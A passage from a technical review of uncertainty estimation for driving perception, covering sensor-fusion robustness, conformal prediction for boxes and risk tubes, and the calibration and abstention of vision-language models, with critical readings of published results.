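| LDU | 62.1 | 65.1 | 62.9 | 65.5 | 63.9 | 0.55 |

CRUISE has a clear lead for motion blur and under-exposure. For over-exposure and lidar noise, it leads LDU by at most half a point. When average precision is calculated at only eleven recall levels, LDU leads instead, by 64.9 to 64.3 for over-exposure and 65.1 to 64.6 for lidar noise.

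The vision-language model accounts for much of the gain. Without it, using only the raw feature distances, the mean was 63.6, slightly below both rivals. Some of the paper's numbers are hard to reconcile. One set of experiments gives the full system 68.9 on corrupted data instead of 65.9, with no explanation. Wang and colleagues also report that the vision-language model adds only 0.01 to 0.02 seconds, although it needs about 3 trillion operations per sensor, compared with 1.2 trillion in total for the rest of the perception model.

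A processing time of 0.70 seconds on a desktop graphics card is too slow for driving at speed, because a car at 20 metres per second covers 14 metres in that time.

The corruptions are also much simpler than real weather. Blurring a camera image leaves the lidar intact, so the program always has one good sensor, but heavy fog or spray can degrade both at once. If both sensors' scores rise to 0.9, the weights return to 0.5 each, as on a clear day, so a planner couldn't use them to tell that the car should slow down. On aiMotive, which includes real rain, CRUISE reached 44.2, better than the 41.2 of the system it builds on but behind two ordinary fusion methods, MSMDFusion (45.0) and BEVFusion (44.9).

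The tests also didn't include an unfamiliar object in front of a working sensor. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a large feature distance can mean either a failing sensor or a valid scene that was absent from the training data, and they rely on the vision-language model to tell the two apart. If the model mistakes a sofa in the road for a sensor failure, the program will suppress the features that show the sofa, and the detector may not produce a box for it.

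## Conformal prediction: sets and boxes with a stated error rate

In conformal prediction, an engineer chooses an error rate, such as 10%, and the method turns the output of an already trained model into a set of classes, or a range of positions, that contains the true answer at least 90% of the time. This percentage is called the coverage. A predicted variance or an ensemble's disagreement can show that one box edge is less certain than another, but not how often the true edge will lie within a given distance of the predicted one. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s onwards. It works with any model, however badly calibrated, but it assumes that the car will meet the same mix of scenes as in the data used to set up the method.

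### The algorithm

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a calibration set of labelled examples that the model did not train on. It has three steps:

1. Compute a score for each calibration example that measures how badly the model's output fits the true answer. For a classifier, this can be one minus the probability of the true class.
2. Sort the $n$ scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and $\alpha$ is the chosen error rate.
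3. For a new image, output every answer whose score is at most $\hat q$.

With 99 calibration scores and an error rate of 10%, $k = 100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the program outputs every class with a probability of at least 0.15. A pixel with probabilities of 0.60 for person, 0.30 for rider and 0.05 for pole gets the set {person, rider}, and a pixel with 0.97 for person gets {person}.

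The proof assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so each of the 100 examples (99 for calibration and one new) was equally likely to be the new one. If there are no ties, the new example's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is at most the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. We can't compute the new image's score without knowing its true answer, but the proof requires only that the score exist.

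To rule out any answers, the method needs at least 9 calibration examples for a 10% error rate and 99 for 1%. With eight examples and a 10% error rate, $k$ is 9, but there is no ninth score, so the program has to output every possible answer.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets, and any single set may be unrepresentative. In *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024) put the actual coverage at 90%, give or take 2 points with 1,000 calibration examples and half a point with 10,000. The uncertainty is greater with video, because a thousand consecutive frames from one drive are nearly identical and provide far less information than a thousand separate scenes.

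### From one number to four edges

For a box edge, the score can be the distance in pixels between the predicted and true positions. If the threshold for left edges is 12 pixels and the detector puts a car's left edge at pixel 400, the interval runs from 388 to 412.

A box is correct only if all four edges are. If each edge's interval fails 10% of the time, at least one could fail up to 40% of the time, so the guarantee for the whole box is only 60%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 10% error rate by four, which allows each edge 2.5%. With 99 calibration objects, the threshold for each edge is then the 98th smallest error, which is the second largest.

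This is wasteful if the edges tend to have large errors on the same objects. Timans and colleagues therefore rank each error among the errors for the same edge, keep the highest of each object's four ranks, and take the quantile of those highest ranks. If an object's four errors always had the same rank, the threshold would again be the 90th smallest error.

They also compared three ways of setting the margins. The simplest uses one fixed margin per class and edge. Another multiplies the margin by the spread of five detectors' predictions. The third trains the network to output a low and a high estimate for each edge, which the conformal step then widens. These are the results on BDD100K, a large driving dataset, with the Bonferroni correction and a 90% target:

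| Margin | Coverage, all objects | Small | Medium | Large | Mean width in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 91.3% | 99.9% | 96.8% | 76.6% | 51 |
| Scaled by ensemble spread | 90.8% | 87.4% | 89.9% | 93.0% | 64 |
| Learned low and high estimates | 90.9% | 97.8% | 94.5% | 80.0% | 52 |

The fixed margin meets the target by covering nearly all small objects but only three-quarters of large ones. Scaling by the ensemble's spread makes coverage more even across object sizes but widens the intervals. Timans and colleagues call their intervals practically tight, but that description is too favorable for small objects. A small object's box covers at most 32 by 32 pixels, so the average interval for one edge is wider than the object itself.

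Without calibration, the intervals were narrow but often wrong. On COCO, intervals from a five-detector ensemble averaged 12 pixels wide and contained the whole box only 21% of the time. Those from Gaussian YOLOv3 averaged 7 pixels and contained it 8% of the time, while fixed conformal margins on one Faster R-CNN averaged 55 pixels and contained it 88% of the time. The comparison may be unfair to the ensemble, since intervals spanning one standard deviation on either side would also contain all four edges 21% of the time if the edges were independent. The ensemble's spread was still informative, because the scaled margins depend on it.

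### When the class is uncertain too

Margins differ between classes, and the detector's label may be wrong, so the program cannot rely on that label to choose a margin. Earlier conformal boxes, such as those for railway signals, covered only one class, so this problem did not arise. Timans and colleagues first build a conformal set of classes with an error rate of 1%, using a separate threshold for each class. For each edge, they then use the largest margin of any class in the set. If the set is {car, truck} and the left-edge margins are 20 pixels for cars and 45 for trucks, they use 45 pixels.

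They multiply 99% by 90% to get a combined guarantee of 89.1%. This assumes the two kinds of error are independent, which is doubtful because a half-hidden truck may be hard both to classify and to locate. The assumption makes little difference here, since adding the two error rates guarantees 89% without it.

In tests on COCO, Cityscapes and BDD100K, this method consistently met its coverage targets for both labels and boxes, with label sets that averaged at most four of the 80 labels. Including all 80 labels also met the targets but made the boxes much wider, while using only the detector's top label left label coverage too low.

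A simpler method adds labels in order of probability until they total 99%. It worked well for boxes until Timans and colleagues changed the detector's temperature. When the detector was overconfident, the sets contained the true label less than 99% of the time, and when it was underconfident, they grew towards including all 80 labels. The conformal thresholds kept their coverage in both cases, although their sets grew when the detector was badly overconfident.

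### Conformal risk control

For an obstacle in a segmented image, a planner may care more about how much of the obstacle the program missed than about whether every pixel was right. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the guarantee to averages of this kind. Suppose the program marks a pixel as obstacle when its obstacle probability is at least $1-\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ marks more pixels, so the share of obstacle pixels missed can only fall or stay the same. If $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the average share missed over $n$ calibration images and $B$ is the largest possible loss, the program uses the smallest $\lambda$ for which

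$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

Here $B$ is 1, the loss when an obstacle is missed completely. With 99 images and a 10% target, the losses may add up to at most 9, an average of 9.1%. The extra term allows for the worst case on the new image. Because the images are exchangeable, the expected share missed on the new image is at most 10%. If every loss is 0 or 1, the rule allows 9 errors among 99 examples, which again gives the 90th smallest score.

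Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, with 1,000 for calibration and 781 for testing. Over 1,000 random splits, the program missed 9.87% of polyp pixels on average against a target of 10%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

On a road, missing 10% of obstacle pixels on average could mean outlining nine obstacles perfectly and missing the tenth. The method also lets an engineer set the loss to 1 whenever the program misses more than half of an obstacle. Neither loss limits false alarms, so a program that marked the whole road as an obstacle would satisfy both.

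The method requires that a more cautious setting never increase the loss, and some natural losses break this rule. Suppose a program accepts 100 pixels, one of them wrong. If a stricter threshold rejects 50 correct pixels, the error rate among accepted pixels rises from 1% to 2%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that with such losses the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. They restore the guarantee by replacing each loss with the highest value it reaches at any more cautious setting, but this makes the output very cautious if the loss often rises as the setting becomes more cautious.

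Theorists are still working on this problem. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares that remedy with one that corrects only the average loss curve. The latter method gives a lower curve but compares it directly with $\alpha$, without the finite-sample term. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the original proof depends on stability, meaning roughly that adding one more example doesn't harmfully change the chosen setting. The guarantee can therefore extend to other losses if the selection rule is stable.

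### What an average of 90% leaves out

The guarantee is an average over cases, so it doesn't apply to any particular scene. Coverage can also be poor for a rare class even when overall coverage meets the target. If 95% of objects are cars with 93% coverage and 5% are cyclists with 33% coverage, overall coverage is 90%. Setting a separate threshold for each class fixes this but requires enough examples of each. COCO's validation images contain only 283 buses, and Timans and colleagues used half of the images for calibration. With about 140 buses for calibration and a 1% error rate, the label threshold is the score of the worst-scoring bus.

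The coverage guarantee for conformal boxes also applies only to detected objects. Timans and colleagues state this limit, and they count a predicted box as a detection only if it overlaps the true box by at least half, which narrows the guarantee further. If a detector finds 74 of 100 pedestrians and its intervals contain the true boxes for 90% of those 74, about 67 of the 100 pedestrians have a correct interval. Of the other 33, 26 were not detected and about 7 have an incorrect interval.

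### A stated error rate that did not hold

*Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* (2026), in the proceedings of the AEiC conference on reliable software, tested a conformal filter on street scenes filmed from bicycles in Lisbon. Three segmentation networks labelled each pixel as path, object or background. Evidential training gave every pixel an aleatoric and an epistemic score, and the program accepted a label only if both scores were below the thresholds for the predicted class. For each class, the researchers chose the largest threshold that kept the error rate among accepted calibration pixels within the target. These are the error rates on accepted test pixels:

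| Network | Path, 1% target | Objects, 1% target | Path, 10% target | Objects, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.5% | 37.4% | 1.4% | 31.9% |
| Mask2Former | 1.3% | 65.0% | 1.4% | 90.0% |
| SegFormer | 98.0% | 0.6% | 35.4% | 0.9% |

Each network missed the target badly on one class. According to the paper, SegFormer missed because its uncertainty scores don't pick out its mistakes on paths. The selection rule is another likely cause. The error rate among accepted pixels can rise as the threshold gets stricter, and the rule has no finite-sample correction, so the standard theorem doesn't guarantee the target.

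Some of the numbers also conflict with the paper's accuracy scores. SegFormer is right on 93% of the pixels it labels as path, and it finds 59% of the true path pixels. If 99% of path pixels are accepted, an error rate of 98% is impossible, whether "path pixels" means those predicted as path or those truly path. The labels add some doubt too, because other networks produced them and people checked only a subset. The study is therefore a good reason to measure error rates for each class on held-out scenes, but poor evidence of how large the errors usually are.

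The researchers also tested the networks on COCO. With DINOv2 and a 1% target, the filter accepted only 2% to 3% of vehicle pixels, and 14% to 16% of those were wrong. The paper attributes these weaker results to dataset shift. But the Lisbon labels have no separate classes for cars and buses, so the thresholds for those two classes presumably came from COCO images. If so, dataset shift would be a poor explanation.

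### Coverage under distribution shift

Suppose a 10-pixel margin fails for 5% of objects by day and 30% at night. If 80% of the calibration objects come from daytime scenes, the margin fails for 10% of them overall, as intended. If a car encounters half its objects at night, the margin would fail for 17.5% of them, and coverage would be 82.5% instead of 90%.

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for this by weighting each calibration example by the ratio of its kind's frequency in use to its frequency in the calibration set. Here daytime objects get a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and night-time objects get 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The weighted failure rate is 17.5%, and the program widens the margin until it falls to 10%. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the method assumes the mix of inputs has changed but the relation between input and answer has not. *Unifying Different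 Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that coverage is exact if the weights equal the true ratio and approximate if they are close to it. Nobody knows this ratio for whole camera images, and weighting cannot correct for conditions missing from the calibration set, such as snow.

An engineer can also set separate margins for day and night. Coverage is then 90% in each condition, so overall coverage stays at 90% however the mix of day and night changes. This still requires labelled examples from both.

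Two papers at the 2025 UNCV workshop developed these ideas on ImageNet classifiers. *WQLCP* (Alijani and Najjaran, 2025) showed that standard conformal sets fell short of their 90% coverage target on shifted versions of ImageNet, which included artistic renditions and deliberately difficult photographs. Vision transformers did better than ResNets but still missed the target. WQLCP's method uses a separate network to compress and reconstruct each image, and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of shift. If the 90th percentile of this error over the test images is above 1, the method multiplies every class score by that value, so more classes pass the threshold. With a factor of 1.5, a class that would otherwise need a probability of 0.15 needs only 0.10.

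The program also reweights the calibration images when it computes the threshold, and Alijani and Najjaran report that the full method keeps its coverage with smaller sets than existing methods. The reweighting is doubtful, however. Each weight is the calibration image's reconstruction error divided by the test image's error, but for a given test image that divisor is the same in every weight, so it cancels out of the weighted quantile. Calibration images that are hard to reconstruct therefore count for more, whatever the test image looks like. The weights also don't estimate the true ratio, so the theory doesn't support the paper's claim to preserve the conformal guarantee. The multiplier depends on the units of the reconstruction error, and it also needs a whole batch of test images, which a car would have to replace with its recent frames.

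The other paper, *The Surprising Utility of Group Partitioning in Improving Conformal Prediction* (Thopalli, Narayanaswamy and Thiagarajan, 2025), takes the grouping approach. It addresses the problem that average coverage can hide coverage that is too high for some images and too low for others, which distribution shift makes worse. Thopalli et al. measured coverage both overall and within groups, using a SwinV2 classifier and, in one version, six groups. Both the calibration and the test images were half clean and half corrupted, so the experiment can show whether grouping spreads coverage more evenly over a known mix of conditions, but not whether it protects against weather absent from calibration.

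### Risk tubes for hazardous objects

*Uncertainty-Aware Vision-based Risk Object Identification via Conformal Risk Tube Prediction* (Fu and Chen, March 2026) applies conformal prediction to deciding which objects near a car are hazardous, and when. The network takes three camera frames and gives every object a risk score between 0 and 1 for each of eight time steps spanning two seconds. A "risk tube" is the set of objects that may be hazardous, with the time interval for each. The program adds phantom boxes in hidden areas, such as behind a truck, so that it can also assign risk to a pedestrian who is not yet visible.

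A classifier assigns each object to one of four categories of risk: interaction, collision, obstacle or occlusion. Every category and time step has its own conformal threshold $q$, calculated from the absolute difference between the predicted risk and the true label of 0 or 1. The program labels a step risky if the score is at least $1-q$, safe if it is at most $q$, and ambiguous in between. With $q = 0.3$, a score of 0.8 is risky, 0.2 is safe and 0.5 is ambiguous. The ambiguous zone is meant to stop an object from flickering between risky and safe. But its width is $1-2q$, so it shrinks as the network's errors grow, when a measure of uncertainty should widen.

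Fu and Chen built about 1,000 scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator, and used a tenth of them for calibration. They counted a hazardous object as covered only if the tube contained its whole risky interval. Tube volume measures how much the program flags. In scenarios with several hazards at once, the results were:

| Method | Coverage | Tube volume |
|---|---|---|
| Everything flagged | 100% | 28.8 |
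| Fixed threshold | 62.5% | 6.5 |
| Bayesian network | 78.7% | 23.3 |
| Conformal, without risk categories | 74.2% | 17.3 |
| Conformal risk tubes | 82.7% | 15.6 |

The risk tubes had higher coverage than every other method except flagging everything, and a smaller volume than the Bayesian network or ordinary conformal prediction. Another table in the paper lists the full method's coverage as 85.7% with exactly the same volume, and the paper does not explain why the coverage differs.

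Neither figure shows whether the guarantee held, because the paper doesn't state a target error rate. The thresholds also apply to one time step at a time. As with the four edges of a box, a 10% error rate at each of eight steps guarantees only that all eight will be correct at least 20% of the time. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) deals with a similar problem in predicted vehicle paths by modelling how errors at different time steps depend on one another. Fu and Chen also keep updating their thresholds during use, which requires the true risk labels. People supplied these labels for the simulated scenes, but a car on the road would not have them.

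The main results use the simulator's true object boxes. With boxes from a detector, coverage in the scenarios with several hazards fell by 10.4 points, to about 72%, and tube volume rose by a third. The other methods lost more coverage.

Fu and Chen then used the tubes to trigger braking alerts for risky objects within 10 metres. They report the number of alerts and the total number of mismatches with the correct braking sequence, which combines false and missed alerts. If both numbers count video frames, as the formula for mismatches suggests, the false and missed alerts can be calculated separately using the correct number of alerts, which was 21.6 per clip.

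| Rule | Alerts | False | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any object within 10 metres | 54.3 | 35.0 | 2.4 |
| Within 10 metres and on a collision path | 36.4 | 20.4 | 5.6 |
| Within 10 metres and in a risk tube | 28.4 | 13.7 | 6.9 |

The risk tubes cut false alerts by more than half compared with distance alone, but they missed nearly three times as many frames in which the car should have braked. Fu and Chen conclude that the tubes reduce nuisance braking "without compromising safety", which these numbers don't support. Some frames may have been missed only because an alert started late or ended early, but at four frames per second, 6.9 missed frames per clip is 1.7 seconds of missing alerts.

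## Vision-language models and open vocabularies

An ordinary segmentation network or detector can output only the classes in its training labels. Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, loosen this restriction. CLIP, which Radford and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares an image with any list of phrases. Other models, such as Qwen3-VL, answer questions about an image in sentences. The two kinds produce different outputs, so their confidence has to be estimated in different ways.

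### How CLIP turns phrases into probabilities

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the other turns a phrase such as "a photo of a car" into a vector of the same length. Training moves the vectors of matching images and captions together and those of mismatched pairs apart. To classify an image, the program scales all the vectors to length 1 and computes the cosine similarity $s_k$ between the image and each phrase, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A softmax then gives

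$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature learned in training. With $\tau = 0.01$, small differences in similarity matter a lot. Here is one image with three lists of phrases:

| Phrases offered | Similarities | Probability of "person" |
|---|---|---|
| person, car, road | 0.28, 0.24, 0.22 | 0.98 |
| person, car, road, cyclist | 0.28, 0.24, 0.22, 0.27 | 0.72 |
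| person, car, road, pedestrian | 0.28, 0.24, 0.22, 0.28 | 0.49 |

Adding the synonym in the last row halves the confidence, although the image is no more ambiguous. An engineer can add up the probabilities of synonyms, but has to know which phrases to treat as synonyms.

Calibration is therefore a property of a model and a class list together. *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models*, by Baumann, Li and colleagues (2024), reports an ECE for CLIP of 1.5% on CIFAR-10 but 11.5% on UCF101, a dataset of human actions. These results suggest that *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) is too general in describing CLIP as well calibrated before any fine-tuning.

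*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) also points out that an unknown object for such a model is one missing from the list of phrases it is given. Suppose a fridge in the road has similarities of 0.20 to "person", 0.17 to "car" and 0.16 to "road". All three are low, but the softmax still gives "person" a probability of 94%. If the engineer adds "fridge" and its similarity is 0.30, the probability of "person" drops below 0.01%. Adding a phrase requires no retraining, but the engineer has to anticipate the object.

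Offering thousands of phrases doesn't fully solve the problem, because more of them will match an image almost equally well. In *ViLU*, Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025) tested how well softmax confidence detects CLIP's mistakes in matching images to captions. The AUROC fell from 92.7% with 128 candidate captions to 83.7% with 32,768. Adding the phrase "unknown object" is no safer, since it has a vector like any other phrase and nothing ensures that the vector for an image of a fridge will be closer to it than to "person".

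SigLIP, a related model, scores each pair of image and phrase separately as a match or not, so adding a phrase leaves the other scores unchanged and all of them can be low at once. This seems better suited to unknown objects, but in a study of human postures, *Language as a Label* (2025) found that SigLIP's scores were flatter than CLIP's, more sensitive to wording and harder to calibrate with one shared temperature.

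### A distribution over the embeddings

CLIP's vector for an image, its embedding, carries no record of how firmly the training data fixed it. Baumann and colleagues replace it with a Gaussian distribution, without retraining the model. Their method, BayesVLM, is a form of last-layer Laplace approximation. Each of CLIP's networks ends in a matrix that projects its features into the shared space. BayesVLM applies the approximation to that matrix and leaves everything before it alone. If $\phi$ is the feature vector of an image and $P$ the trained matrix, the embedding $g$ becomes

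$$g \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(P\phi,\; (\phi^\top A^{-1}\phi)\,B^{-1}\bigr)$$

Here $A$ summarises the features of a sample of training images and $B$ the curvature of the loss, each with a small correction. The factor $\phi^\top A^{-1}\phi$ gets smaller as more training images have features in the same direction as $\phi$, much like a squared Mahalanobis distance. Phrases get a distribution in the same way.

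The curvature of CLIP's training loss is harder to estimate because the loss compares each caption with all the others in its batch, so the examples aren't independent. Baumann and colleagues therefore treat the images with the captions held fixed, and then the captions with the images held fixed. They estimated the curvature from about 327,000 image-caption pairs.

Next, the program needs the similarity between two uncertain vectors. If the image embedding has means $\mu_i$ and variances $\sigma_i^2$, and the phrase embedding has means $\nu_i$ and variances $\omega_i^2$, the expected similarity is approximately

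$$\mathbb{E}[s] \approx \frac{\sum_i \mu_i\nu_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2)}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\nu_i^2+\omega_i^2)}}$$

If an image's mean vector has length 1 and its total variance is 0.21, all its similarities are divided by 1.1, which is equivalent to raising the temperature by 10% for that image. A phrase's variance affects only that phrase's similarity, so it can change the predicted class. The program also computes the variance of each similarity and shrinks the logits accordingly, using the same kind of approximation as SNGP. With $\tau = 0.01$, a standard deviation of 0.02 in every similarity would lower the 0.98 in the first row of the table above to 0.90.

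Baumann and colleagues compared the calibration error of four methods on seven sets of photographs. The values are percentages:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Flowers-102 | UCF101 | Mean of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.45 | 6.59 | 11.52 | 6.24 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.88 | 5.51 | 3.61 | 3.75 |
| Test-time augmentation | 2.02 | 9.63 | 11.75 | 6.52 |
| BayesVLM | 0.72 | 4.22 | 3.57 | 2.28 |

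BayesVLM had the lowest error on every set, but it and temperature scaling are nearly equal on negative log-likelihood, a proper scoring rule. Each does better on some sets, and the largest difference is 0.06. BayesVLM's main strength may be its speed, since it adds less than 5% to the running time, while this form of test-time augmentation needs 80 times the computation.

None of the seven sets consists of street scenes. Like other last-layer methods, BayesVLM can't tell two objects apart if CLIP gives them the same features.

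### A separate predictor of failure

ViLU leaves CLIP untouched and trains a second, small network to predict whether CLIP's answer is wrong. Its inputs are the image vector $z_v$, the vector of the phrase CLIP chose, and a mixture of all the candidate phrases $z_1, \dots, z_K$, weighted by their relevance to the image:

$$z^\alpha = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k\, W_V z_k, \qquad \alpha = \text{softmax}_k\!\left(\frac{(W_Q z_v)^\top (W_K z_k)}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

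The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned, and $d$ is the length of the vectors. The mixture gives the network information about which other phrases were close alternatives to the chosen one. In one of Lafon and colleagues' examples, CLIP labels an American Eskimo dog "Siberian husky" with high confidence. A predictor that receives only the image has no information about whether "American Eskimo dog" was among the candidate phrases.

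Training needs only a correct-or-incorrect label for each image's CLIP prediction, and mistakes get extra weight when they are rare. The mixture helps more when the list changes. On ImageNet, with its fixed 1,000 classes, it raised the AUROC from 88.8% to 89.5%. On CC12M, a collection of web images where every batch has new captions, it raised the AUROC from 88.9%, barely better than softmax confidence, to 95.2%.

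The table gives the FPR@95 for failure detection in percent, where lower is better:

| Test | Softmax confidence | BayesVLM | ViLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52.1 | 44.9 | 7.7 |
| ImageNet | 71.3 | 70.3 | 47.4 |
| Mean of 13 labelled datasets | 70.6 | 65.1 | 29.9 |
| CC12M captions | 58.8 | 53.3 | 25.2 |
| Mean of 12 datasets, ViLU trained only on CC12M | 70.5 | – | 68.6 |

ViLU's gains are large in the first four rows, where it had learned from labelled examples of the same dataset, which the other two methods don't use. In the last row it had not, and the gain is only two points. Lafon and colleagues write that ViLU beats softmax confidence on all 12 datasets in this test, but in their own figures it does worse on four, including photographs of cars (84.1 against 73.4). A predictor trained on ImageNet photographs was also slightly worse than softmax confidence on sketches of the same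 classes, until five labelled sketches per class brought its FPR@95 down from 73.1% to 54.4%.

A car maker would therefore need labelled mistakes from its own cameras in the relevant weather. A small set may be enough, since ViLU beat the softmax baseline with 2.5% of ImageNet's training data. The tests also always include the correct phrase among the candidates. They measure whether ViLU detects a confusion between two listed objects, but don't show how it handles an object missing from the list, such as a fridge.

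### Three sources of confidence in a written answer

A model that answers in sentences generates one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and computes a probability for each. The probability of an answer with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_L$ is the product

$$P(\text{answer}) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(w_l \mid w_1,\dots,w_{l-1}, \text{image}, \text{question})$$

Multiplying a vision-language model's token probabilities to score its confidence in an answer needs no extra computation and works reasonably well for "yes" or "no". For sentences, the score reflects uncertainty about wording as well as facts. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a score of only 0.35, and the model splits probability between "a person is crossing" and "someone is walking across the road", even though a planner should treat them as the same answer.

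Running the model on the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, avoids this problem. The program groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups, a measure usually called semantic entropy, which *HARMONY* (2025) describes. If six of ten answers report a pedestrian and four report a clear road, the entropy is 0.67 nats. Counting identical answers would not work because different captions can describe the same traffic scene equally well, as *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes.

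As with ensembles, a model's answers can agree and still be wrong. They all start from the same internal representation of the image, so if it strongly favors a wrong answer, they agree on that answer. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) found low entropy on ambiguous images that the model got wrong, and higher entropy when the researchers perturbed the image instead of relying on random variation in wording.

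The third source is a percentage that the model generates when asked for one. *VMMU* (2025) collected these percentages on a Vietnamese test of questions about images. GPT-4.1's percentages averaged 96.8%, with an ECE of 48.2%. Those from OpenAI's o3, which generates a chain of reasoning before answering, averaged 56.7%, with an ECE of 17.7%. Both models are now old, but the problem persists in at least some fields. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that every open model it tested was overconfident about medical images, including the larger ones.

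Training can improve a model's stated confidence. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to give separate confidence scores for its visual perception and its reasoning, and combines them using the harmonic mean, so 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45. But when *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied the model's written description and reasoning, the visual confidence score hardly changed in 64–73% of cases for the original Qwen3-VL-8B, and in 70–79% after VL-Calibration's training. Such a score can match average accuracy and still be little help in finding wrong answers.

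Token probabilities are the sensible default for estimating a vision-language model's uncertainty when answers are short and fixed. For longer answers, if there is time, the default is to query the model repeatedly with slightly altered versions of the image and compare its answers. A confidence percentage stated by the model itself needs the most checking before anyone relies on it.

### Measurements on driving images

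Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested five models on driving questions, with clean images and with four artificial kinds of damage. Glare did the most harm on 1,117 questions about multi-camera scenes from nuScenes. The AUROC column shows how well an uncertainty score, based on the entropy of the answer and the contribution of the relevant image regions, separates right answers from wrong ones. All values are percentages, clean first and then with glare:

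| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 → 29.5 | 49.5 → 63.4 | 67.0 → 60.0 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 → 29.8 | 54.7 → 63.3 | 63.5 → 55.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 → 37.2 | 29.5 → 40.4 | 64.7 → 52.1 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 → 36.4 | 23.8 → 22.0 | 61.6 → 54.9 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0 → 45.1 | 19.1 → 21.9 | 51.7 → 55.2 |

If overconfidence accounts for all of Qwen's calibration error, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 92% on clean images and 93% in glare, even though glare reduced its correct answers by nearly a third. On another set, taken from French driving theory tests, DriveFusionQA had the lowest ECE of the five models on clean images (13.5%), but its AUROC was 49%, so its confidence was no better than guessing at identifying wrong answers.

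Overall accuracy can also hide a bias toward one answer. Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, asked six open models yes-or-no questions about driving in bad weather, such as whether to turn on the headlights. PaliGemma and SmolVLM both answered 66.7% of them correctly. PaliGemma was about equally accurate whether the right answer was yes or no, but SmolVLM was right on 86% of the questions whose answer was no and only 44% of those whose answer was yes. Such a bias raises a model's score when most of the correct answers in a test set are the one it favors. According to *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025), about 78.6% of the answers in one popular set are "Going Straight", so a model can score well on it without any image.

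### Questions the image cannot answer

A single photograph can show a car clearly without showing whether it is moving. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) contains 20,151 driving questions built around such cases. Each question comes with two sets of camera frames. One is sufficient to answer it, and the other lacks something essential, such as the earlier frames or a second camera, so the model should decline to answer.

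Without special training, five models answered between 30% (Gemma-4-12B) and 71% (LLaVA-OneVision-7B) of the questions that lacked the necessary evidence. They did worst on questions about motion. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83% of these correctly when given enough frames, but it both answered correctly with enough frames and declined when the evidence was missing on only 1%. It usually located the relevant vehicle too, so a correct box around the car did not indicate that the evidence supported the answer.

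Fine-tuning on about 13,000 such pairs cut unsupported answers from 51% to 1.7% for Qwen and from 30% to 0.4% for Gemma, and raised accuracy on the answerable questions. This is the most encouraging result in the area, but the test questions have the same form and come from the same dataset as the training questions, so the models may have learned which kinds of frame go with which kinds of question. A harder test would use fog, or a hidden pedestrian that the question doesn't mention.

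Models seem to reject nonsensical questions more readily than questions for which the visual evidence is missing. In an example from *TRAPSBench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, described the path of a fully hidden object, including timestamps and a rebound off a wall. When asked about "the weight of the red color" in a video, it replied that the question was invalid. The wording alone shows that this question is invalid, whereas recognising that an object is hidden requires a judgement about the image. Asking the model first whether the image allows an answer might help, but *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) warns that this doesn't test whether a model declines when someone simply asks the question.

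### What they add on a vehicle, and what they cost

Adding phrases to a CLIP-style model takes little compute, because a program can compute the phrase vectors once and store them. A thousand phrases then add only about half a million multiplications per image vector. But CLIP assigns phrases to a whole picture, and driving requires the object's location. CLIP could plausibly name objects that an anomaly detector has already found. A wrong name would then do limited harm, because the car would avoid the object anyway.

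Models that answer in sentences can describe relations a class map leaves out, such as a cyclist looking over their shoulder, but they are much slower. Mammen and colleagues considered only models with at most ten billion parameters, to limit latency and computation. The most informative of the three confidence estimates requires several answers, which makes it the hardest to use while driving. If one of these models took half a second per answer, generating ten answers one after another would take five seconds, in which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 100 metres.

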